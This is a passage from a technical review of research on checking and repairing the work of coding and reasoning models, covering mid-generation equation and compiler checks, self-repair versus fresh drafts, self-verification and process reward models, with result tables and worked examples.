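More frequent and specific feedback did stop the rise in erosion. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) ran 35 of the 36 problems with four newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. After every turn in which the agent changed code, their software sent it a list of the changed functions with a complexity above 6, with an instruction to simplify them. Average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint for all four models. Without any messages, average erosion ended between roughly 0.43 and 0.83, so newer agents still write eroded code without feedback.

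Some agents got no measurements, only a general reminder to keep their functions readable, and for Haiku this removed most of the erosion. Chapados and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effect of the numerical limit from that of the measurements or their timing.

Much of the improvement came from splitting functions, as in the library example. When the researchers recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three of the models. But those models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches, so the agents did more than move code around.

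The cleaner programs did not work any better. Complexity reports changed the share of hidden tests passed at the final checkpoint by 0.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +1.8). Chapados and colleagues expect a benefit in much larger code bases but have no evidence for it yet.

### Design, difficulty or context

If removing nearly all erosion doesn't raise the pass rate, erosion is probably not the main reason that pass rates fall, at least over eight checkpoints. The original data also suggest this, since the correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was only −0.02, compared with −0.21 for the program's length. Length and erosion both predicted a higher cost, but length was the stronger predictor.

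Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested the effect of messy code more directly. They made six pairs of code bases that behaved identically but differed in cleanliness, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 33 tasks on both versions. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On clean code, it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Messy code therefore seems to affect how much work an agent does more than whether it succeeds. But each task started from a fresh copy, so problems could not accumulate from one task to the next.

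Later checkpoints may also be harder. Parsing three languages is harder than searching for a string, and new features have to work with a growing number of old ones. In *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of 320 successive requests for 32 web applications, agents did worst when a request combined features from several earlier requests. SlopCodeBench does not control for difficulty, since nobody gave the agents the later requirements together with a sound program to extend.

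*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 development tasks from the histories of seven open-source projects. Agents either started each task from the project's own code or continued from the code they had produced so far. Their score combines how much of the new functionality works with how little of the old functionality breaks. Agents scored over 80% when they started from the project's code and at most 38% when they continued from their own. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% from the project's code and 21.1% from its own. The requests were the same in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

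The agents in that study kept adding working features at a fairly steady rate, but they failed to keep the old ones working. In the later tasks, a growing share of Claude Opus 4.6's failures came from earlier tasks. This suggests that ordinary bugs that the agents never fixed cause many of the later failures.

Longer context is harder to rule out as a cause. SlopCodeBench deletes the conversation after every checkpoint, so self-conditioning on old replies can't explain its results. But the agent still has to read a longer program each time and may copy the patterns it finds there. Deng and colleagues had agents work through a continuous stream of tasks, so their two conditions differ in accumulated history as well as in the starting code.

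None of these experiments isolates the kind of design choice that code_search is meant to test. Trivedi and Schmitt deliberately gave both versions of a code base the same architecture. Erosion and verbosity don't measure architecture either. A library program could score zero on both if its functions were short and tidy, even if they all worked only for one book per borrower. To measure how much harder such a limit makes later changes, researchers would need two programs that pass the same tests, one whose table holds a single title per borrower and one whose table holds several, and would have to give an agent the same next requirement for each.

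## Checking while the model is still writing

In most of the experiments so far, a mistake stayed in the text until the model detected it, and everything the model wrote in the meantime could build on it. An outside check that judges each step as soon as the model finishes it can make that period very short. Mathematics suits this kind of check best because derivations contain many equations, and a computer can test most of them without information about their purpose.

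### Testing each equation

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built such a checker from ordinary software, without a second language model. It looks for newly completed equations as the model's output arrives. If the model writes R = 12 × 15 = 168, the checker splits this into R = 12 × 15 and 12 × 15 = 168. It skips the first, because an equation with a lone symbol on one side is usually a definition. It also skips equations whose two sides contain different symbols, such as *x*² + 2*x* + 1 = 0, which usually state a condition to solve. These rules are rough, so the checker skips some equations that it could have tested.

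The remaining equations go to SymPy, a computer algebra system, which replaces any symbols with sample numbers, then calculates both sides and compares them. Suppose a model expands (*x* + 3)² as *x*² + 9. With *x* = 2, the left side is 25 and the right side is 13, so the expansion is wrong. One clear disagreement is enough to prove an error, but a wrong equation can still pass if its two sides happen to agree at the values tested. Each test takes about 25 milliseconds and runs on the computer's main processor while the model continues writing on the graphics chip.

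If an equation fails, the software stops the model and deletes whatever the model wrote after the faulty line. It then adds a message, worded as if the model had written it, that begins "Wait, the line above is not correct" and gives the two values that don't match. The faulty line stays so that the message can refer to it. The model then continues and has to find the correction itself. If SymPy can't evaluate an equation or takes too long, the software doesn't intervene. It intervenes at most three times per problem.

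The deletions averaged 1.4 to 15.6 tokens, depending on the model, so the check comes before the model has built much on the mistake.

### Where the gains fall

Elimelech and colleagues tested three open models on 2,700 easy and intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics. Each model attempted every problem five times with the checker and five times without it. In the table, a flagged answer is one with an equation that fails the test.

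| Model | Correct without checks (%) | Correct with checks (%) | Answers corrected at least once (%) | Gain on flagged answers (points) | Extra tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4 | 68.0 | 53.1 | 10.2 | 6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2 | 48.2 | 41.5 | 6.4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 7 |

The researchers ran the same tests on the finished text from the unchecked runs, without telling the model, to find which answers would have been flagged. Corrections raised accuracy on flagged answers by 6 to 10 points and made no measurable difference to the others, which the software had not interrupted. The overall gain is therefore roughly the share of answers flagged multiplied by the accuracy gain on those answers. For Qwen3-30B, 53% of answers were flagged and their accuracy rose by 10.2 points, which gives an expected overall gain of 5.4 points, close to the measured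 5.6.

An answer with a failed equation was sometimes still correct. Without corrections, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of its answers wrong, but at least 53% contained a failed equation. So at least 15% of its answers, or more than a quarter of the flagged ones, were correct. Either the model recovered by itself or the flag was a false alarm.

The researchers also grouped the problems by how many of four unchecked attempts were right, and measured the gain on the fifth attempt. For Qwen3-30B, problems solved in one, two or three of the four attempts gained 8.4 to 8.8 points and accounted for about 82% of the total improvement. If a model never solves a problem, it probably lacks a method, and a message that one line is false doesn't supply one. If it always solves the problem, there is nothing to gain. If it solves the problem only some of the time, it can find a method but sometimes makes mistakes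 carrying it out, which an equation checker catches. The pattern is less clear for the smaller models. Gemma also improved on problems it had failed all four times, and about two thirds of Qwen3-4B's gain came from problems it had solved once.

This experiment is weaker evidence about timing because it compares immediate checks only with no checks, and not with running the same tests on the finished answer and then sending the model back to the false lines. It also doesn't test the word "Wait" on its own, which can prompt models to correct their work.

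### True equations in a wrong solution

The checker tests each equation without using the question or the lines above. In the bakery problem, it would catch 12 × 15 = 168 but pass the later lines, because their arithmetic is correct. It can therefore catch the mistake only at the line where the model makes it. If the model instead writes "that makes 168 rolls" in words, that line has no equation to test, and the checker will miss the mistake.

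A misread question, such as taking £3 for the price of a roll, gets through in the same way. The checker can't object to a bad strategy either, or to a formula that doesn't apply to the problem. In the ASyMOB tests, it found a false equation in only 22% to 72% of the wrong answers, depending on the model. (A trained verifier can also score reasoning in words, at whatever intervals the experimenter chooses, but its scores are less certain than arithmetic.)

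A checker that ignores the question can also raise false alarms. If the problem says *x* is positive, then √(*x*²) = *x* is correct, but a checker that tries *x* = −2 gets 2 on the left and −2 on the right, and flags an error.

### Asking for a draft program

A reasoning model may think for thousands of tokens before it writes any code, and a compiler can't check that reasoning. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) get draft programs from the model while it is still reasoning. At regular intervals, their software copies the unfinished reasoning into a second run of the same model and adds a line that makes the second run stop reasoning and write its program. The main run continues in the meantime.

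The software then compiles the draft. If compilation fails, the software deletes what the main run has written since the copy and inserts the compiler's error message, the earlier failed attempts and an instruction to try something different. If the draft compiles, the software reports this to the model and prompts it for the final answer. The limit is five failed corrections, after which the system returns no solution.

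The programming tasks use Lean 4, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. The model writes a function in some tasks and a specification in others, meaning the exact conditions that a function's inputs and outputs must satisfy. Bhat and colleagues applied the same approach to arithmetic and logic, with a different draft and checker for each task. For example, in a logic puzzle about who lives in which house, the copy lists the assignments made so far, and a solver tests them against the clues.

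The table gives results for the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. "Best of two" means running the model twice and counting the problem as solved if either answer is right, which assumes that someone can recognise a right answer. It uses about twice as many tokens as a plain run.

| Task | Plain (%) | With interwhen (%) | Tokens, plain run = 100 | Best of two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean functions | 56.1 | 71.6 | 134 | 65.6 |
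| Lean specifications | 25.4 | 37.0 | 127 | 33.9 |
| Game of 24 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 62 | 98.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 95.5 | 97.9 | 106 | 98.4 |
| Largest logic puzzles | 79.2 | 89.6 | 103 | 94.3 |
| Mazes | 88.5 | 98.6 | 133 | 90.4 |
| Maps | 74.7 | 87.5 | 153 | 79.1 |

The gains were 12 to 16 points on code and 2 to 13 on arithmetic and logic. With a second model, QwQ-32B, they were 7 to 20 points on code and 2 to 10 on the other tasks, and token use ranged from 88% to 187% of a plain run.

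Checks save tokens in the Game of 24, where the model must combine four numbers to make 24. When a draft expression uses each number once and equals 24, the problem is solved, so the software can stop the model immediately. A compiler can't confirm that a program solves its problem, but the software still prompts the model for a final answer once a draft compiles, because Bhat and colleagues noticed that models sometimes wrote a draft that compiled and then a final program that didn't.

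They also tested the effect of timing by running the same checkers only on finished answers, with up to four attempts either way. Early checks raised accuracy from 88.8% to 97.9% on mazes and from 74.8% to 85.3% on maps. But on these tasks the final check covers much less than the early one. In a maze, for example, it is applied only to the final answer, such as the number of turns, and not to the path. The end-only runs used almost exactly as many tokens as a plain run, so the final check apparently rejected hardly anything. The gain therefore comes mostly from checking the path at all, rather than from checking it early.

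The Lean functions are a better test, because the compiler does the checking in both cases. Accuracy was 76.5% with early checks and 64.0% with checks at the end, using similar resources (226% and 216% of a plain run). But the end-only version seems to have rerun the model without showing it the error message, so some of the 12.5-point difference may come from the message rather than from the timing of the checks.

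An early check is most useful before the model does something that can't be undone. Interwhen normally lets the model keep writing during a check, but it makes an AI agent wait before any tool call that changes something, such as issuing a refund. In a simulated telecoms help desk, checks using only rules from the company's written policy raised Qwen3-30B's success rate from 32% to 42%. Bhat and colleagues raised it to 88% by adding rules based on the model's earlier failures and checks based on each customer's request.

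### Compiling half a program

Interwhen always compiles a complete draft. A compiler given half a program reports errors for missing brackets and for functions that the model hasn't written yet. A useful check has to separate these errors from real mistakes.

Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, do this for Rust, a language that forbids a program to change a piece of data while it still needs an earlier reference to that data. Their main example works roughly like this:

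```rust
let header = &message[..8];
message.drain(..8);
let urgent = header.
```

The first line makes "header" refer to the first eight characters of a message, and the second removes those characters. This is only a potential bug so far, because the code is valid as long as it never uses "header" again. The word "header" in the third line could still be the beginning of a longer name. The dot after it rules that out, so the program is now using the old reference, and nothing the model writes afterwards can make the code valid.

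To detect this, the software closes the unfinished function with a placeholder that can stand for a value of any type, then runs the ordinary Rust compiler on the result. The compiler reports the conflict, and the model can go back and make "header" a separate copy. In the original example, the report comes four and a half lines before the end of the function.

A stricter method, constrained decoding, prevents the model from writing any token that would make a valid program impossible. In this example it would forbid the dot. The model would then have to turn "header" into some other name, without being told why and without being able to repair the first line.

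Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues proved, for a small version of Rust, that their method never rejects a program that could still be completed. For the full language, they argue feature by feature that the same holds. They compared the method with compiling only at the end, using seven models on two kinds of task, translating from C and writing code for recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, the early check led to fewer compiler errors and more programs that worked correctly.

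### Two hundred checks per translation

In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) checked programs while a model translated them from one programming language to another. Their software runs the compiler whenever the model finishes a statement, a block or a function. If the code passes, the software saves that point. If the code fails, it returns to an earlier point, shows the model the error message and lets it try again.

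This study tests timing more directly than the equation experiment because, in both conditions, the model received compiler errors and could try again under the same token limit. In the comparison condition, it received the errors only after finishing a whole program. With Qwen3-4B, checking early raised the share of programs that compiled from 72.3% to 82.0% for C to Rust (300 programs) and from 33.3% to 46.0% for JavaScript to TypeScript (150 programs), and used fewer tokens on average.

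For Rust, the software ran about 209 checks per program at about 0.05 seconds each, and the average time per program fell from 245 to 193 seconds. For TypeScript, it ran about 260 checks per program, which also looked for missing type annotations and took 1.8 seconds each, and the average time rose from 589 to 1,091 seconds. Whether early checking saves time therefore depends on how fast the checker runs as well as how many tokens early checking saves.

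Early checks also stopped some errors from spreading. Zhou and colleagues looked at programs that failed on a plain first attempt but compiled with early checks, and counted errors of the kinds that appeared in both attempts. In TypeScript, the model typically made half as many of these errors with early checks, because an uncaught wrong type causes a new error wherever the program uses the value. In Rust, early checks typically didn't reduce these errors.

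Detecting an error early was not enough by itself. On 100 of the Rust programs, the full method reached 85%. This fell to 74% when the software withheld the error messages during writing, and to 70% when the software stopped at the first error and left the repair to a fresh attempt.

Early checks can do worse than checks at the end. With Gemma-4-E4B on Rust, they did better while the token budget was small, but with the full budget they reached only 86.0%, compared with 93.5% for checks at the end. Most programs eventually compiled with late checks, and on the remaining hard ones, starting over worked better than local repairs. Zhou and colleagues also describe an earlier version of *Trellis* (2026), a system that runs a compiler alongside the model and holds back error messages until there is enough code to confirm them. It used less time and fewer tokens than repair at the end, but both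 approaches removed nearly all compiler errors.

### The cost of a false alarm

The software in Zhou and colleagues' study ignores errors about undefined names that the model may define later. For TypeScript, it also ignores four kinds of type error until the program is complete, because the model often can't fix them sooner. Each exemption lets some real errors through for a while.

Bhat and colleagues explain why this can be worthwhile, using the same kind of two-state model as in the first section. There, an error rate of 0.01 and a repair rate of 0.10 kept a solution on track about 91% of the time. Suppose that a checker now flags half of all off-track steps, and that the model repairs half of those it flags. The repair rate becomes

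0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30,

and the solution is on track 0.30 / 0.31, or about 97%, of the time.

Now suppose that the checker also raises a false alarm on 5% of the on-track steps, and that each false alarm throws the model off track half the time. The rate of going off track rises to

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0345.

The solution is then on track about 90% of the time (0.30 / 0.3345), slightly less often than with no checker. These rates are only illustrations, but they show that a checker that runs hundreds of times per program needs a very low rate of false alarms. Bhat and colleagues prove that a checker with no false alarms can't lower the chance of being on track, provided its corrections work at least as well as the model's own recovery.

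### What a pass is worth

Nothing the model writes later can make a false equation true or the Rust program with the dot valid, so an early rejection is as reliable as a late one. Mathematics and programming differ when a step passes the check.

In many mathematics problems, a model's answer is correct if an unbroken chain of true equations connects it to the expression in the question. The equation checker can't tell whether the chain starts in the right place or has gaps, but each equation it confirms helps establish that the answer is correct. Valid lines of code don't give the same support, because a compiler checks them against the rules of the language and has no description of what the program is supposed to do.

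In Zhou and colleagues' results, early checks increased the number of Rust programs that compiled from 217 to 246, but there is no sign that more programs were correct. The number that behaved like the C original in every test was 28 with late checks and 25 with early ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

In the interwhen experiments, by contrast, a compiler check did produce more working programs. Bhat and colleagues counted a Lean function as correct only if it passed its tests, and they observed that the models usually had the right idea but struggled with Lean's syntax. A compiler check helps when syntax is the main obstacle, but it can't replace tests on the finished program when the model has misunderstood the task. The library program, for example, would compile after every statement despite its faulty table.

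## Testing the finished program, then repairing it or starting again

A compiler accepts the library program at every stage, but a test can expose the faulty table once the functions for lending and listing exist. This one lends two books to the same person:

```python
lend("Ana", "Emma")
lend("Ana", "Persuasion")
assert books_out("Ana") == ["Emma", "Persuasion"]
```

The last line fails because the program returns only "Persuasion". A check on the program's first line could not have revealed this, because later code might still have kept the extra loans elsewhere.

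Programmers usually run such tests in a loop called self-repair. The model writes a whole program and software runs the tests. If a test fails, the model receives its program and the error message, then writes a new version. This repeats until a version passes or the budget runs out.

The error message gives the expected and actual results, but not the location of the fault. The fault could be in the table, the lending function or the listing function. If the model wrongly suspects the listing function, it may rewrite that function several times without fixing the fault. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that further repair attempts rarely help once a coding agent has committed to a wrong diagnosis.

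### Repair or another draft

Instead of repairing a program, the model can discard it and write another from the original description. Repair should be compared with starting again because any second attempt raises the chance of success, even if the model learns nothing from the first. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of problems on its first try and 68.8% after up to eight test-guided repairs. It solved more, 74.9%, with up to eight fresh drafts instead of repairs.

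Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing programs with writing new ones, allowing each strategy the same total number of programs. They tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of contest and interview questions. Ten drafts with one repair each solved 5% more problems than 20 fresh drafts, but two drafts with ten repairs each solved 3% fewer than 22 fresh drafts. The researchers suggest that with more initial drafts, at least one is more likely to be nearly right and therefore easy to fix. GPT-3.5 gained very little from repair on the same problems.

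They also found it hard to predict when repair would work better than starting again. Models succeed at repairing their programs more often on easy problems, but a fresh draft is also more likely to work on those.

### A budget of four attempts

Suppose a model can write four programs for each task, and 30% of first drafts pass the tests. If every fresh draft has the same 30% chance, all four fail with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%, and the model solves 76% of the tasks. If it instead writes one draft and then makes repairs that succeed 20%, 10% and 5% of the time, all four programs fail with probability

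0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.48,

and it solves 52%.

Repair would do as well as starting again if each repair also succeeded 30% of the time. If the success rate halves with every round, as it does here, the first repair would have to succeed 48.5% of the time. If only the first repair improves, it would have to succeed 60% of the time.

However, the 76% assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose instead that each draft has a 60% chance of passing on half of the tasks and no chance on the other half. First drafts still pass 30% of the time overall, but a task whose first draft failed is more likely to be one the model can't solve. The table shows the percentage chance that each attempt succeeds if all earlier ones have failed.

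| Strategy | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Solved within four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh drafts, tasks equally hard | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 76 |
| Fresh drafts, half the tasks impossible | 30 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 49 |
| One draft, then repairs | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 52 |

Repair now does slightly better than starting again, with the same repair rates as before. A repair is worthwhile only if it succeeds more often than a fresh draft would on the tasks that have already failed, and that success rate can be much lower than the rate for first drafts overall.

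Real tasks seem to be even more uneven than those in this example. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 runs by coding agents and found that most attempts at the same task ended the same way. On a scale from 0 (attempts are independent) to 1 (they always agree), the runs scored between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas the example with impossible tasks would score 0.43. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites an agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks with one attempt and 49.5% with five fresh ones. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 86.7% with five.

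### Measured repair rates

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, measured repair rates close to those in the example. Llama 3.1 8B passed 110 of the 164 HumanEval problems on its first attempt. It then repaired 10 of the 54 failures in the first round (19%), 4 of the remaining 44 in the second (9%) and 1 of the remaining 40 in the third (2.5%). After four rounds of repair it had solved 76.8% of the problems, compared with 79.9% for five fresh drafts.

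For the three larger models, repair did at least as well as fresh drafts. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems with repair and 90.9% with fresh drafts, Llama 4 Scout solved 89.6% and 86.0%, and Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way. Repair also used fewer tokens with all four models. But the models always picked their most probable token when repairing and chose more randomly when writing fresh drafts, so the error messages were not the only difference between the strategies. Repair's lead with Llama 3.3 70B was also only four problems.

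*Try Again, Don't Look Back* separates the effect of showing a model its failed program from the effect of showing it the test output. Each model had up to eight retries on problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. It received the original problem alone, its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong, or its failed program with the test output. In a fourth condition, the model also had to explain the failure before rewriting the program. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

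| Model size | Problem alone | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Same, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3 billion | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

The two smaller models did worse when the prompt included their own failed program, and the test output made no measurable difference. Models given the failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when given only the problem. Performance dropped most for models with poor first drafts. When a weak model reuses its draft, that draft is usually bad, whereas a stronger model's failed draft may need only a small change. This difference would also explain why repair did relatively better with the larger models Arimbur tested.

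İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, found that test results matter even for models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The study covered 290 task-model pairs in which all eight earlier programs had failed. Four fresh drafts solved 26 of these pairs. Four retries solved 8 when the model saw only its failed code, 11 when it also saw generic remarks about the code, and 26 when it saw actual test results instead of the remarks. The advantage of real results over generic remarks reversed in a small separate sample, so it is still unclear how much such small models learn from a failed test.

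Whether a repair succeeds also depends on the kind of error. In Arimbur's HumanEval tests, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name and 66% of syntax errors, but only 45% of cases where the program ran but returned a wrong result. The library program failed in this last way.

### When a fresh start helps

Repair soon stops paying off. In Arimbur's experiments, the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of the total improvement. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe the decline with an exponential curve,

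*E*(*t*) = *E*₀*e*^(−λ*t*),

where *E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of repair attempt *t* and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11, so it halves in less than one attempt. Adnan and Kuhn fitted the curve to 17 models, though the fit was poor for three of them, and report that most lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts.

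Differences in difficulty between tasks could produce such a curve on their own, as they did for fresh drafts in the example with impossible tasks, so the decline doesn't show that repair itself gets worse.

In a second, more informative experiment, Adnan and Kuhn gave nine models six attempts per problem and deleted the whole conversation at the point where the curve predicted a loss of 50% or 80%. The model then started again from the problem statement with its remaining attempts. Llama 3.1 8B solved 82.3% of HumanEval this way, up from 72.6% with continuous repair, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 improved from 84.1% to 92.1%. Sixteen of the 18 combinations of model and restart point did better than continuous repair. A fresh start should not have helped if the only problem had been that the remaining tasks were hard, so some of the models were probably stuck on their earlier drafts.

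Reasoning models may get stuck less often. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini kept improving over successive rounds, while models without reasoning training levelled off early.

Restarting is more wasteful in a long agent run, because the agent loses everything it has learned about the code base. Srinivasan and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate restarts partway through, under a fixed token budget. Letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 settings. Predictions of failure triggered the simulated restarts before any final test, and these predictions were no better than chance at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task. The results therefore provide little evidence about restarting after a failed test.

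Restarting partway through a run can be worthwhile if it is well timed. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used measured success rates to find 30 runs with a point where restarting looked better than continuing. Restarting there succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 26% for continuing. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered the expected success rate by 7 points.

### Keeping the diagnosis

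Yang argues that a system should always clear the context before trying again, because the failed attempt makes later mistakes more likely. His main evidence is an agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts in the same context, whereas three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. But agents that started fresh each time fell short of the rate expected from independent attempts by about twice as much, so the shortfall could be explained just by some tasks being harder than others. Yang's formula for contaminated retries matches the 81.2% exactly, but he calculated the amount of contamination from that number.

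Clearing the context also removes useful information. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models repeat a failed action because of the action's wording, not the error message. A complete restart deletes both the action and the message that diagnosed the failure, so the model may make the same mistake again.

One solution is to start a new program but keep a list of known errors. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) tested this on agents that write programs for machine-learning competitions. The agents had been making each attempt without knowing about bugs found in the others. When a second component gave them this information, repeats fell from 46% to 7.8% of one agent's bug encounters, and the share of its programs that ran without errors rose from 54.7% to 79%.

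A fresh context doesn't always help, though. In a small experiment in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), with 20 attempts per condition, it changed how agents failed but didn't make them succeed more often.

### Feedback from outside the model

In the repair experiments, the model tried to fix a program only after a test had shown that it was wrong. Models do much worse when they have to work out for themselves whether a program is wrong. İşcan cites *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, a 2024 paper which found that models asked to reconsider their answers without outside information could become less accurate.

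When a program fails a test, the model still has to work out why. Olausson and colleagues had 16 programmers explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4's repairs succeeded 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it used the programmers'. On a quick reading, 32 of 80 explanations by GPT-4 were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of 80 by the programmers. The programmers also sometimes said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

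In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models judge their own finished answers, those of related models, and those of models from other families. The nine problem sets covered mathematics, logic and general knowledge, but not programming.

Lu and colleagues measure the value of a judge by imagining that a model keeps writing fresh answers until the judge accepts one. The accuracy of the accepted answers then equals the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. The benefit, which they call verifier gain, is

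gain = precision − accuracy without a judge.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong, so precision is 82%, a gain of 22 points over the model's 60%. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers, precision drops to 63% and the gain to 3 points.

Models were more like the second judge when they checked their own work. They gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers by models from other families. The more similar two models' answers were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73%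 of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

If this carries over to programming, tests are most valuable when they don't come from the model that wrote the program. A model whose program allows only one book per borrower is unlikely to write a test in which somebody borrows two.

### Functions as steps

A trained scorer could judge code before it is ready to run, but someone has to define a step. In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) treated each line as a step. To label a partial program, they had a model complete it up to 20 times, and counted the partial program as correct if any completion passed all the tests. They then used the scorer to give another model extra rewards during training.

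A single line often means little, and a long program may have hundreds. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses whole functions as steps. It prompts the model to put the main function first and the helper functions below it, each with a short description of its purpose. In the library program, such a description might read "store the borrower's current book, replacing any earlier one", which would make the hidden assumption explicit.

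The scorer is a process reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained to predict how likely a partial program is to lead to a correct one. The training labels come from sampled completions and are noisy, so the method adjusts them to make the scorer better at predicting whether finished programs pass their tests. For each problem, a model writes eight programs. The scorer rates each one after every function, and the method selects the program with the highest average rating.

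| Method with o4-mini | Solved, of 131 LiveCodeBench problems (%) |
|---|---|
| One program | 77.1 |
| Best of eight, scored line by line | 78.1 |
| Best of eight, scored as whole programs | 79.4 |
| FunPRM | 80.9 |
| FunPRM without function steps | 80.1 |
| FunPRM without adjusted labels | 80.2 |

FunPRM solved about five more problems than a single program did, but only about one of those depended on the function steps. Most of the improvement apparently comes from using a trained scorer to choose among eight programs. With four weaker models on a larger set of 454 problems, FunPRM added 2 to 3 points.

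The scorer can rate unfinished programs, but these experiments used it only to compare complete ones. They therefore didn't test whether abandoning a bad program after its first function would save work or improve the outcome.

### Checking a plan before the code

*Planning-Driven Programming* (Lei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) moves part of the testing to before the model writes any code. The model first writes a plan in words, then follows it step by step on the visible tests (the examples that come with the problem) and compares its results with the expected ones. If they differ, it revises the plan. It also reviews the intermediate results before writing the program.

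One problem is to return the *k* largest numbers in a list, in ascending order. GPT-3.5's plan was to sort the list in descending order, take the first *k* numbers and reverse them. For the list −3, −4, 5 and *k* = 3, the plan gives −4, −3, 5, which is correct. But the program GPT-3.5 then wrote left out the reversal and returned 5, −3, −4.

The work on the plan still helped with the repair. After a failed test, the model compares the values the program produced with those it worked out from the plan. Here the model used the comparison to find the missing reversal, then added it. The sorting line was the same in the faulty and corrected programs, so checking that line could not have found the mistake.

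The table compares this workflow with other methods using GPT-3.5. The debugger, LDB, repairs a finished program using values recorded while it runs.

| Method | HumanEval (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One draft | 74.4 | 67.4 |
| Unchecked plan, then one draft | 77.4 | 69.2 |
| One draft, then LDB | 82.9 | 72.4 |
| Checked plan, then draft and repair | 89.0 | 76.0 |

With GPT-4o, the workflow solved 98.2% of HumanEval and 34.7% of CodeContests, a much harder set of competition problems. The comparison with LDB is not quite even, because the workflow allows up to 12 rounds on the plan as well as 12 on the code. Some of the gain may come from these extra attempts rather than from checking the plan early.

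The plan and the program can also both pass the visible tests and still be wrong. When Lei and colleagues used a version of HumanEval with about 100 more hidden tests per problem, the 89.0% fell to 77.4%. The library program could fail in the same way if none of the examples in its description has one person borrowing two books, because a plan with one title per borrower would then pass every check.

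## Checking every few steps instead of every step

Much mathematical reasoning is written in words that an equation checker can't test, so researchers usually score it with process reward models. These scores are only estimates, so when a search program deletes low-scoring candidates, each check may remove a mistake but may also discard a good solution.

*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often such checks should happen. In its program, Variable-Granularity Search, the verification granularity *g* sets the number of steps from one check to the next.

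### Beam search and best-of-N

With *g* = 1, the program is a beam search. The model writes several alternatives for the next step, the verifier scores each partial solution, and the program keeps the best few, called beams, and deletes the rest. In the bakery problem, the model might write one first line with 168 rolls and three with 180. A good verifier would give the line with 168 a low score, and the program would delete it before the model built on it.

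In best-of-N, at the other end of the scale, the model writes N complete solutions, the verifier scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. Neither method gives the model feedback on what it did wrong, as a compiler's error message would, so the program can remove a mistake only by choosing a solution that doesn't contain it.

Suppose the program keeps four beams and tries four branches from each. The model starts by writing 16 alternative first steps, and then the program runs this loop:

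1. The verifier scores the 16 candidates, and the program selects the best four.
2. The model extends each of the four by *g* − 1 steps, with no check.
3. The model branches by writing four alternatives for the next step of each, which makes 16 candidates again.
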